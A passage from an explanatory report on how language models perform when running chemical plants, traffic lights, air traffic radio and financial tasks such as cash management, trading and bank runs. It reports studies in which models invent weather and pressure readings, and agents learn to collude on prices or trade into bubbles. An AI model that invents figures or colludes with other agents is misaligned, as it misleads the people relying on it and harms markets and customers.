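In one failure, which resembles the leaking drum, Sonnet had less time to reason and misdiagnosed a disturbance caused by the mix of raw materials as a sticking valve. It activated the wrong protective function and kept correcting setpoints until the liquid in another vessel reached its high limit and the plant tripped. Every command had passed the automatic checks. With more reasoning, the same model identified the real cause, activated the right function and cut production in stages to keep the levels under control.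 Alhazmi rightly presents this as a single case, since Sonnet's other 38 runs with less reasoning all succeeded.

A conventional controller with two extra protective functions also kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs. A simple table of rules that reacted to alarm thresholds, using the same information and commands as the models, did equally well by this measure. The models were better at diagnosis. Sonnet identified the true cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the rule table did so in two. A correct diagnosis helps a maintenance crew decide what to repair, even if it didn't change whether the plant stayed within its limits. The scoring was generous, though, because one correct diagnosis at any point in a run was enough.

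Sonnet also ran the plant more cautiously than the conventional controller, feeding about 19 percent less of one raw material in the dangerous runs. That left slightly more room below the pressure limit. A plant owner might accept the lower feed during an emergency, but running this way all the time would be expensive.

### Were any of the faults new?

In all these simulated plants, the basic automation had no response to the faults that mattered. But the researchers had chosen every fault, and in most cases had also told the models what the possibilities were.

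OperAItor's diagnosis software could only choose from a catalogue of named faults. The plant database linked those faults to symptoms and useful commands, so a diagnosis of a failed reflux pump brought up the command to start the standby pump. The files for the fixed-rule checks also contained the 20 benchmark cases. In Alhazmi's study, the model had to choose one of twelve diagnoses. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses the same Tennessee Eastman plant and gives its models a complete list of six possibilities, including normal operation. Choosing from a list that always contains the right answer is easier than an operator's task when something unknown has broken.

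The models may also have learned about the test plant in training. Decades of published research describe the Tennessee Eastman process and its standard disturbances, and the training data probably included this research. Alhazmi gave the models no worked examples or special training, but that doesn't remove what they had already learned. The acetone plant is a better test in this respect, because its chemistry is partly invented and its creators released it after the tested models had finished training.

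A defender of these studies could answer that familiar faults can still be hard to handle. At Buncefield, a stuck gauge and a failed switch were both familiar problems, but together they caused the disaster. Human operators also practise on simulators with faults that their instructors have chosen. OperAItor's ten scenarios with several faults are therefore a fair test of something that happens in real plants. However, in four of the five combinations that the better models usually survived, the main remedy was still to start a standby pump. These models usually failed when a combination included a leaking drum or lost condenser cooling.

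A harder test would remove a fault from the catalogue, the database and the checking software before the model encountered it, and would let the model answer that none of the known faults fits. The checks would be less useful in such a test because, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, a digital twin can't simulate a fault that nobody has described to it. These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which might do much better.

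The scoring would also have to change. When a fault is unknown, the best decision may be to stop the plant in an orderly way or call for help. The models in OperAItor had no command for an orderly shutdown, and Alhazmi's models had one but never used it in a completed run. Both studies counted any shutdown as a failure, so neither can show whether a model would recognise when to stop the plant or call for help.

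## How do language models perform at traffic lights and in air traffic control?

Controlling traffic lights is in some ways easier for a language model than running a chemical plant, because the possible commands fit in a short list and separate hardware guards against the most dangerous one. Air traffic controllers choose from a far wider range of commands and give most of them by voice. The evidence for both jobs comes from simulations and a replayed radio transcript, not from working roads or live airspace.

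### Choosing the next green light

A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together, such as northbound and southbound traffic going straight on. The controller selects the next phase and sets its length. The simplest controllers follow a fixed timetable, whatever the traffic.

MaxPressure, a rule that Pravin Varaiya published in 2013, responds to queues instead. For each movement, it takes the queue waiting at the light and subtracts the queue on the road ahead. It then adds up the results for each phase and gives green to the phase with the highest total. Suppose a junction has two phases:

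| Phase | Movement | Queue at the light | Queue on the road ahead | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Northbound | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| A | Southbound | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | Eastbound | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | Westbound | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Phase A scores 8 and phase B scores 11, so B gets the green light. More cars are waiting for phase A (21, compared with 12), but many of the northbound cars would only join another queue. A cheap computer can calculate these scores almost instantly, and the rule needs no training.

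### Training a model for one junction

In *OracleTSC*, Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on two simulated junctions, using real traffic data from Hangzhou, China, and Cologne, Germany. Every ten seconds, the model received the number of vehicles queuing or approaching in each lane, wrote out its reasoning and chose a signal phase. The table shows average travel times for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which did best after training, and for some of the systems it was compared with.

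| Controller | Hangzhou (seconds) | Cologne (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing (30 seconds) | 553 | 157 |
| MaxPressure | 304 | 58 |
| Three specialised reinforcement-learning controllers | 104–117 | 51–67 |
| Llama 3, untrained for the task | 595 | 74 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 147 | 53 |

In Hangzhou, the language model did worse than a fixed timetable before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning closed about 90 percent of the gap to the best specialised controller, but journeys still took about 40 percent longer than under that controller. In Cologne, where queues were much shorter, the fine-tuned model matched the specialised controllers. These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance because Jacob and colleagues reported the best saved version, which they chose by its results in a test run.

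Specialised controllers can also perform poorly. Two other reinforcement-learning methods averaged 309 and 491 seconds in Hangzhou, no better than MaxPressure. An adaptive method called SOTL averaged 212 seconds there but 1,359 in Cologne.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model only cut travel time in Hangzhou to 391 seconds. Most signal changes barely affect the queues, so the model earned a small reward for many choices that achieved little. Jacob and colleagues therefore subtracted a fixed amount from each reward, which turned small gains into losses. They also had the model answer each question eight times and rewarded it for consistent answers, provided the chosen signal phase had worked well. The first change alone cut travel time to 175 seconds, the second alone to 204, and both together to 147.

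The training only partly carried over to a new junction. A model trained in Cologne averaged 518 seconds in Hangzhou, which was better than an untrained model but far worse than MaxPressure. A model trained in Hangzhou averaged 61 seconds in Cologne, just behind MaxPressure.

Since the best specialised controllers still outperform language models in Hangzhou, the main reason to prefer a language model there is that it explains its choices. Before training, one model's explanation contradicted itself and mixed up the names of the signal phases. After training, its explanations were short and orderly. Jacob and colleagues caution that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decisions. With MaxPressure, an engineer investigating a traffic jam can reconstruct a decision exactly from the queue lengths.

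### Newer models on larger networks

Newer models do much better without any special training. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive chat models and two typed decision models: TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. A typed decision model picks an option from a list and gives a probability for each, without writing an explanation.

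Each controller ran four simulated road networks for half an hour, choosing a phase every five seconds. Zhang and colleagues repeated this three times with different traffic. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds.

| Controller | One junction | One junction in Cologne | Grid of four junctions | Three junctions in Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 19.40 | 8.98 | 8.34 | 6.24 |
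| MaxPressure | 6.00 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Green for the largest queue | 6.03 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 53.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.64 |
| Jev | 3.65 | 1.21 | 0.32 | 4.76 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 4.37 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 62.83 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.32 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 37.26 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.88 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| GPT-6 Luna (chat) | 3.76 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

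All six language models easily beat fixed timing on the first three networks. They also beat MaxPressure at the first junction and on the grid.

The models had much more trouble with the three connected junctions in Cologne. The spread of DeepSeek's results implies that two runs were normal and one had an average wait of more than 100 seconds. GPT-6 Luna Decisions must have had an average wait of more than 30 seconds in at least two of its three runs. An operator who had tested either model only on the smaller networks would have had no warning.

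The simple rule that gives the green light to the largest queue also had one disastrous run, so this kind of collapse isn't unique to language models. That rule ignores the road ahead and can send cars into a jam. The models received figures for the road ahead, but the description of each option mentioned only the cars waiting at the light. This may have led some models to make the same mistake.

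Shorter waits didn't always mean more traffic got through. DeepSeek had the shortest waits at the first junction, but only 351 vehicles an hour completed their trips, compared with 404 under fixed timing.

Speed is less of a problem here than in most industrial control loops. Jev typically answered in 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and the chat models in 0.9 to 1.8, well within the five seconds between decisions. But the software queried the model about one junction at a time, so four typical answers from GLM would take five to six seconds. On a real road, it would have to query all four junctions at once. Cost isn't an obstacle either. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, a year of decisions for one junction would cost about $440 with Jev and just under $1,000 with Claude Haiku.

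In a separate test at the first junction, all four chat models had the shortest waits on their lowest reasoning setting. By contrast, written reasoning removed the instability in Rosenthal's distillation tests, so engineers can't assume a setting that works for one process will suit another.

### The same traffic in a different format

The layout of the data mattered more than the choice of model. In one version, the typed models received a list of lanes with their queues and had to work out which lanes each signal phase would serve. In the other, software had already grouped the lanes by phase and added up their queues.

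The average wait at the first junction was 297 seconds when Jev was given the plain list and 3.65 seconds when the software had grouped the data. For GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the waits were 409 and 4.37 seconds. Although both models could choose only permitted phases, the plain list led to waits at least 15 times as long as those under a fixed timetable. Zhang and colleagues didn't give the plain list to the chat models, which might have coped better by reasoning in writing.

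Ordinary code therefore did an essential part of the work. If a supplier later changed the format of its sensor data, the operator would have to retest the whole controller. Conventional software also depends on its data format, but it often stops with an error when a field is missing or misplaced, whereas a language model still returns an answer.

One published example request, from two minutes into the simulation, lists the longest waiting time for one phase as 552 seconds. No car could have waited that long by then, so the figure is probably the combined wait of many cars. Both typed models still chose that phase, with probabilities of 93 and 99 percent. The list of options included no way to report that the data looked wrong.

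Zhang and colleagues also tested how wording and the order of the options affected models on a different task, predicting which of three kinds of transport Swiss travellers had chosen in a survey. When the question asked what the traveller "did choose", Jev's accuracy ranged from 46 to 63 percent depending on the order of the options. When it asked which option was best for the traveller, accuracy varied by only about two points. If the same effect exists at traffic lights, a controller that always lists its phases in the same order could favour some roads for years without anyone noticing.

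### Crashes, ambulances and slow pedestrians

MaxPressure wastes green time when a queue can't move. Suppose a crash blocks the eastbound lanes in the earlier example and the queue there grows from 7 cars to 20. Phase B's total rises from 11 to 24, so the rule keeps giving the green light to cars that can't move. A police officer directing traffic would give that time to phase A.

*Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) gives a traffic officer's job to a language model. A conventional controller still chooses the phases, but it multiplies the pressure of each movement by a weight, which the model adjusts after reading a short description of the incident. If the model sets the eastbound weight to zero, phase B's total falls to 4 and phase A gets the green light. If the model responds late or not at all, the controller keeps using the old weights.

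The model could also consult a database of six past reports, three about crashes and three about roadworks. A second call to a language model checked each answer, and the system stored the answer and the verdict for future use. Wei and colleagues ran hour-long simulations of one junction with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, both fairly old by late 2026.

In heavy traffic with MaxPressure, the full system cut the average delay after a crash from 306 to 232 seconds. For roadworks, it cut the delay only from 140 to 135 seconds. The database was important. In one roadworks example, a model without it gave the blocked lanes a weight of 0.5 instead of zero.

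Wei and colleagues describe two other incidents as unforeseen because the database contained nothing like them. In one, an ambulance needed priority, and in the other, elderly pedestrians needed more time to cross. These are the results in heavy traffic with MaxPressure:

| | No language model | DeepSeek, first time | GPT-4o, first time | DeepSeek, second time | GPT-4o, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
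| Average ambulance delay (seconds) | 98 | 5 | 71 | 0 | 6 |
| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time (percent) | 30 | 84 | 98 | 99 | 99 |

These are large improvements, but they are weak evidence that the system can handle unexpected events. Ambulances are routine in city traffic, and engineers have long designed signals that give them priority. The checking model's instructions already include the rule that a lane's capacity falls when something blocks it and rises when it gets priority, and all four incidents fit that rule.

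A very short program could do the same by setting the weight to zero for blocked lanes and to the maximum for priority lanes. Wei and colleagues didn't test such a program, just as Vyas and Mercangöz didn't test a simple rule for starting a standby pump.

In the second attempts, the models also faced the same incident again after feedback from the checking model, so those results show learning from correction. The first attempts are the fairer test, and the two models differed widely on them. GPT-4o did very well with the pedestrians but cut the ambulance's delay only from 98 to 71 seconds.

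A badly prepared model can perform worse than no model. When the models received only a basic description of the task, without step-by-step guidance or the database, the share of elderly pedestrians who crossed in time fell from 30 percent without a model to 16 percent with GPT-4o and 4 percent with DeepSeek.

The simulation also gave the model a correct description of every incident, including its location. On a real road, reports from cameras or drivers could be wrong or malicious, and the model might take green time away from an open lane. If the checking model approved that decision, the database would supply it as guidance for the next incident.

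A harder test would include incidents other than blockages and requests for priority. If thick smoke covered the whole junction, for example, the right response might be to stop traffic in every direction. The model couldn't do that by changing weights, because the controller always gives some phase a green light.

### What the signal cabinet prevents

The roadside cabinet at a modern junction usually contains a safety device, which American engineers call a conflict monitor, that works independently of the controller. It measures the voltage on the lamp circuits and checks the lights against a list of permitted combinations. If two crossing roads both get a green light for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor cuts off the controller and switches the junction to flashing lights, whether the cause is a damaged wire, a programming error or a language model.

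In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, software also restricted the models to permitted signal phases and enforced a minimum green of five seconds and two seconds of yellow between phases.

A conflict monitor can't prevent gridlock because it checks which lamps are lit but not whether traffic is moving. In the worst runs on the Cologne network, cars waited more than 100 seconds on average, yet the lights could have shown only permitted combinations throughout. The monitor also can't detect that an ambulance is stuck at a red light or that a green light is serving a blocked lane.

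A language model running the lights is unlikely to cause a collision by showing green to crossing roads, but it could bring a whole district to a standstill, because a queue that reaches back to the previous junction blocks traffic there too. People could die if fire engines and ambulances can't get through.

### Sounding like an air traffic controller

Air traffic control has no device like the conflict monitor to check a controller's spoken instructions before the pilot hears them. Pilots can question an instruction, and airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment, though many small aircraft don't.

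Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested how well language models could act as air traffic controllers. They transcribed the radio calls from one real flight, a sightseeing trip around San Francisco Bay in a small Cessna. They then gave each model the pilot's 36 messages one at a time, and the model replied as the controller.

The test used nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five sets of instructions ranging from a few lines to a long script. Each model ran with and without an example transcript from a different flight. The conversation history contained the model's own earlier replies in half the conversations and the real controller's words in the other half. Each combination ran three times, for a total of 540 conversations.

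Another model, GPT-5.5, scored a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. They averaged about 4.1 for using the aircraft's callsign properly and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. Even GPT-5.4, the best model overall, got 2.9 for correctness. The example transcript made replies sound more like a controller's but didn't make them noticeably more correct.

The exact scores are uncertain. GPT-5.5 scored only the replies that most resembled the real controller's, so typical replies were probably worse. But a human expert who rescored 180 of them gave an average of 3.8 for correctness, compared with GPT-5.5's 2.9. The expert could see GPT-5.5's scores, so this wasn't an independent check, but both rated correctness lowest.

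Ghazanfari and colleagues consider fluent phrasing combined with wrong instructions the most dangerous pattern, because people listen less critically to someone who sounds competent. A controller who stumbled over the phrasing but gave the right instructions would be a smaller risk.

### How one mistake led to the next

Like the vending-machine agents, the models could be misled by their own earlier mistakes. Ghazanfari and colleagues measured this by replacing the models' earlier replies with the real controller's words, then scoring each new reply from 0 to 1 for its overlap with what the controller said next.

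With the longest instructions, seeing the correct history raised the models' score from 0.16 to 0.22, and all nine improved. Without it, their replies began to drift from the real controller's within the first ten exchanges and never recovered. Correct history brought no improvement with the three shortest sets of instructions, so accumulating errors are a risk in some set-ups but not in every long conversation.

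In one example, a model answered only "Roger" three times in a row. The third time, it should have ended radar service and told the pilot to contact the tower at Hayward. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so each bare "Roger" made another more likely. Replacing the model's earlier replies with the correct ones removed that pattern and showed the model what a full instruction looks like. The model then gave the right tower and radio frequency.

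The instructions were also at fault. The longest version requires the model to answer "Roger" to fifteen kinds of pilot message, including all three in this example. The model was apparently following these bad instructions, and the correct history helped it depart from them.

The researchers had asked a pilot to find mistakes in replies produced with the shorter instructions, then added prohibitions and examples to prevent them. They deliberately made the longest version excessive to test whether instructions could become too specific, and it scored worst. A new rule in a prompt can affect how the model responds to everything else, whereas a programmer can often add a rule for one case to ordinary code, such as the software behind the 2023 British flight-plan failure, without affecting other cases.

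But the correct history also included the real controller's wind and air-pressure readings, and models that had seen these began to give readings of their own with made-up numbers. Their average score for avoiding invented information fell from 2.9 to 2.4. Pilots use the pressure reading to set their altimeters, and an error of a tenth of an inch of mercury changes the displayed altitude by about 100 feet.

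In live use, the model would have no human controller's replies to use in place of its own. Starting each decision with a fresh prompt can limit drift in a plant, but in air traffic control this would work only if software kept a reliable record of the instructions each aircraft is following.

### Talking is not the same as separating aircraft

Ghazanfari and colleagues tested the models' responses, not whether the models could keep aircraft apart. The models had no radar picture or live weather data, so they sometimes lacked the information needed to give the right instruction. A model with access to both might do much better.

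The pilot's messages were also fixed in advance, so the flight continued as if every instruction had been correct. A real pilot would have questioned some of the replies, which might have interrupted the series of "Rogers" or caused more confusion. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current language models should stay out of the control loop but could draft routine messages or help with training.

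A controller's main job is to keep aircraft a safe distance apart, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at high altitude. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is testing agents that aren't language models on this task. The agents direct simulated aircraft in a digital twin of British airspace, and the researchers assess them against standards used to train human controllers.

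This is a more relevant test for an automated controller, because an agent that speaks perfectly but lets two aircraft get too close would fail. But the training standards were designed for people with ordinary human judgement, so an agent could meet them and still respond strangely to a situation that no instructor thought to include.

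## What could go wrong if language models ran payments, lending and trading?

Factory equipment physically limits what a bad command can do, but a payment system does not. The acetone plant's pump moves about 27 kilomoles of liquid an hour, and no command can make it move 27,000. But a payment system will send $10 million as easily as $10,000 if the account holds enough and nobody has set a lower limit.

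There is also less time to correct mistakes with money. The acetone plant's operators had about 45 minutes to replace a failed pump, whereas a large payment between banks can settle in seconds and is then normally final, so the sender can only ask for the money back. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that older financial AI predicts or advises, but a payment instruction itself changes rights and obligations.

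Finance also differs from a factory because people and programs react to what the model does. Customers who see money leaving a bank may withdraw their own, and traders who expect a large sale may sell first, whereas the liquid in a tank doesn't respond to a forecast of its level. An engineer can test a plant controller on a digital twin, which is a simulation of the plant, but a simulation of a market would have to predict how every other trader would respond to the model's trades.

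Finance has an advantage over factories in that exchanges and courts can sometimes cancel a bad trade, while an explosion can't be undone. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices.

### Managing a bank's cash

Banks send each other large payments through systems such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in Britain, which settle each payment individually. To send a payment, a bank needs money in its account at the central bank. Keeping a large balance there is expensive, but keeping too little delays payments, so cash managers try to fund outgoing payments with incoming ones.

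Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, gave this job to OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Their working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes three short scenarios.

In the first, the bank had $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and might have to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs at every tested probability of the urgent payment from 50 percent down to 0.5 percent, and in seven of ten runs at 0.1 percent. Changing the amounts to millions or billions made no difference.

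In the second, the bank owed payments of $1 and $2, with a 90 percent chance of receiving $2 and a 50 percent chance of needing the urgent $10. In nine of ten runs, o3 sent the $1 and held the $2. Aldasoro and Desai call this not fully optimal. If the incoming $2 arrived, the bank could have sent either payment and still had $10 left. If it didn't arrive, sending either one left the bank short. Holding the $2 rather than the $1 therefore reduced a possible shortfall by $1 without making it less likely.

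In the third scenario, the model had to decide how much money to set aside for three periods of uncertain payments. It chose $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two. Choosing $5 was sensible, but the published summary of the model's reasoning understates the chance of having to borrow. The summary gives 0.045 percent, which counts only the case in which both expected receipts fail to arrive. One missing receipt is enough if the urgent payment is needed, so the chance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8 percent, 40 times as high. The error did no harm here because setting aside another $5 would still have cost more than it saved at any ordinary interest rate.

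Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode complete an online questionnaire. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help in such cases. This is encouraging, but the question already offered checking and flagging as options.

The working paper concludes that o3 closely replicates prudent cash management. Its evidence supports a weaker claim, because each scenario fits in a paragraph and involves only one bank, and the study didn't compare o3's choices with those of human cash managers.

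### When every bank waits

A cautious choice can cause trouble when every bank makes it. Suppose four banks form a ring, each with $10 million at the central bank. Each owes the next bank two payments of $1 million and might need to make an urgent payment of $10 million in the next period, so each bank faces o3's first scenario.

If all four banks send their payments, each pays out $2 million, receives $2 million and still has $10 million. If they all wait, $8 million in payments stays in the queue and no bank is any safer.

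But a bank deciding alone can't count on receiving anything. Let p be the chance of the urgent payment, C the cost of delaying it, and d the cost of holding the two small payments for one period. If the others wait, sending costs the bank p·C on average and waiting costs d. So the bank does better to wait whenever

p·C > d

Suppose C is $50,000 and d is $100. Waiting is cheaper whenever p is above 0.2 percent. At 1 percent, a probability at which o3 always held the payments, sending would cost $500 on average and waiting would cost $100. In the next period, each bank faces the same choice with a longer queue and waits again. The payments remain stuck, although every bank has enough money to pay and every agent has made a reasonable choice. Companies waiting for this money may be unable to pay their own suppliers.

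Human cash managers have the same incentives, so this failure isn't new, but they can phone one another. Payment systems also have defences. Some identify payments that cancel out and settle them together, which would clear this ring immediately. Others require banks to send a certain share of the day's payments by set times. Galbiati and Soramäki simulated such rules in *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007) and found that banks needed to keep more money available. Aldasoro and Desai leave the question of how several AI agents would interact to future research.

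### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding means copying other traders instead of using one's own information, and it can push prices far from what an asset is worth. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals in London traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Each participant saw the earlier trades and a private hint that was right 70 percent of the time.

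In one version, the price starts at 50 and adjusts fully after each trade. If the first two traders buy, it rises to about 84. A third trader with a bad hint should then value the asset at 70 and sell, because the price already reflects the first two purchases. Traders should therefore always follow their own hints in this version.

Hansen and Lee gave the task to four models: two versions of Claude, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Depending on the version of the game, the models followed their hints in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models traded regardless of their hints in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

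This is the best evidence that language models could make markets calmer, but it covers only one kind of herding. In a conference discussion of the study, Haoyang Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to AI is public, and asked what would count as a private hint. If a thousand agents read the same bad news and sell, each is acting on its own information, but the price falls just as it would if they had copied one another. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this second kind of herding out of their study.

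A bank's trading agents may also behave differently from off-the-shelf models, because the bank would presumably tune them for profit. In some versions of the game, copying others is the profitable choice, and the models copied more when Hansen and Lee told them so.

The models were also sensitive to colour. When a green hint meant a high value and a red one a low value, they did about as well as with the original neutral colours. When Hansen and Lee swapped the meanings, the models gave very few sensible answers. This problem could plausibly arise in practice, because stock-market screens in China use red for rising prices.

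### Bubbles among language-model traders

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested models in a market where forecasts help to create the price. Six traders repeatedly predict the price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3, while safe savings earn 5 percent. The price is

p = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six traders predict 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the asset's actual value. If all six predict 200, the price is about 193. A forecast of more than three times the asset's value therefore nearly matches the resulting price, so traders have little reason to change it.

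The researchers ran markets of 50 periods with six copies of the same model and defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Five of the 15 models produced bubbles, and four of those did so in every run. Human groups had produced bubbles in five of six earlier markets. GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini Flash models kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven models also avoided bubbles, but their forecasts were less accurate or biased.

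Mixing the models made the outcome much harder to predict. In a market with six different models, only two of which caused bubbles on their own, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs. Some appeared only after 25 calm periods, so a firm watching until then could easily have concluded that the market was stable.

Saxena and colleagues put a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which had formed bubbles. Gemini first predicted a price of 60, then began to follow the trend because that earned more. It averaged 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen traders, but made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini, also a stronger model, made the swings milder in the same position but averaged only 320 points. A firm choosing between the two on profit would pick Gemini, which made the market less stable.

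*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues mathematically that using a variety of models, an obvious defence against herding, doesn't remove herding that comes from the agents' responses to one another. The mixed-market results fit that argument. However, the experiment used six traders who only made forecasts, so it differed greatly from a real stock market, where others can profit by betting against an inflated price. It also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

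### Collusion, and traders that learn by trial and error

Traders collude when they coordinate to earn more than competition would allow. Much of the evidence of AI collusion in markets comes from reinforcement-learning programs rather than language models. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which such programs learned in simulation to coordinate their trades without any agreement to do so.

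The closest evidence on whether language models would collude as traders is about setting prices for goods. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites Fish and colleagues (2024), whose language-model agents learned to collude in a repeated pricing game. This makes collusion between language-model traders plausible, but a trader in a large market has far more competitors than a seller in that game, and collusion gets harder to sustain as the number of competitors grows.

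The two kinds of AI can also fail in opposite ways, as Anand and colleagues found when they tested both as investors in a fund. Of 50 investors, 30 could either take out 1 unit immediately or stay. The fund had to sell assets at a loss to pay those who left. With W investors leaving, each one who stayed received

2θ · (50 − 1.25·W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. Suppose θ is 0.6. If nobody leaves, staying pays 1.2. If all 29 of the other active investors leave, it pays only 0.79. The break-even point is 20 departures, so an investor should stay only if fewer than 20 others are likely to leave.

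The reinforcement learners coordinated well but became too cautious when the fund could default. At θ = 0.6, staying then pays 2 with a probability of 60 percent and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.2. After each result, a learner set its estimate of the value of staying to 90 percent of the old estimate plus 10 percent of the result. Two defaults in a row reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 1.08 and then to 0.97, which is below the safe payment of 1. The learner then leaves, and because it rarely tries staying again, its low estimate is seldom corrected.

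The language model, DeepSeek's R1, calculated the average payoff and largely avoided this mistake. But where the right choice depended on the other investors, copies of the model with identical instructions made different guesses about them, so some left the fund and others stayed, even at a temperature of zero. This weakens the common assumption that copies of one model will act alike, but it makes the outcome hard to predict. When the copies each received slightly different information about the fund, their decisions became more consistent.

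### Could agents speed up a bank run?

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day. That happened without language models, but many other customers of troubled banks are slow to act, and software that monitors their accounts could remove that delay.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in cash. If customers withdraw $1 billion an hour, the bank has 15 hours to borrow from the central bank or find a buyer. If customers' AI agents withdraw the same $15 billion in ten minutes, the bank runs out of cash before its managers have met.

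*AgentBank* (2026) illustrates why such a bank would still be attractive. It proposes a bank for AI agents that buy data and services from one another. In tests that combined bursts of agent spending with past lending data, pooling the agents' money left 52 to 77 percent less of it idle than giving each agent its own fully funded wallet. But the pool is cheaper only because it doesn't keep enough money available to pay every agent in full at once, which also exposes it to a run.

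*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models as depositors and creditors. In the first game, fifteen copies of one model each held a deposit at a bank that would survive if enough of them left their money in. Over twelve rounds, they could see the bank's finances from the previous round but couldn't communicate. In the second game, eight creditors decided whether to demand repayment from a borrower or extend their loans. The researchers ran each game five times per model, then repeated the games but let the models join a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing money.

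| Model | Bank survived, no coalition | Bank survived, with coalition | Borrower avoided default, no coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GLM | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

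Without a coalition, the bank failed in 77 percent of trials and the borrower in 83 percent. Depositors played by DeepSeek always saved the bank, but creditors played by the same model always brought down the borrower, so a model that passes one test can fail a closely related one.

These failure rates shouldn't be read as forecasts. Fu and colleagues designed the bank so that it could survive but might easily fail. When they made conditions easier for four of the models, it still failed in 17 of 20 runs. They had no human group for comparison. The rules they describe also include no deposit insurance, which gives most ordinary customers of real banks little reason to join a bank run.

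The way the agents made decisions may also have added withdrawals. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and software then used that probability to draw the action at random. An agent that gives 5 percent in every round seems to have decided to stay, yet it has a 46 percent chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds. If the agent had to choose between staying and withdrawing itself, it might have stayed throughout.

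The coalition cut the bank's failure rate from 77 to 26 percent, partly because members couldn't withdraw immediately. Depositors who hadn't joined were also less likely to withdraw, with an average probability that stayed near 20 percent instead of rising towards 53 percent as it did without a coalition. Paying depositors to stay worked less well, partly because the promised payments weakened the bank's finances.

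### Lending

There is much less evidence about loans. None of the studies discussed here gave a language model real loan applications and measured how consistent its decisions were. The closest is an investment experiment, *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, in which irrelevant details changed the models' recommendations even though their probability estimates stayed close to correct.

If the same thing happened in lending, a model could correctly estimate that two applicants each had a 4 percent risk of default, then approve one and reject the other because of an irrelevant remark in a letter. A bank that checked only the risk estimates would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, it would have to submit the same application several times with irrelevant details changed and compare the decisions. The bank could also use the model only to summarise documents or estimate risk, and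 let a fixed rule make the decision. That would remove this inconsistency.

Unfair loan refusals are also harder to detect than failed payments. A bank eventually learns which borrowers default, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Rejected applicants usually can't compare their results with those of similar people either.

### What the financial authorities say

According to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, said on 1 April that firms haven't yet deployed AI agents in ways that would create a systemic risk. But the committee also warned, in the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, that risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms expand their use of advanced AI.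 It asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disputes this and says it is running simulations, including tests of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

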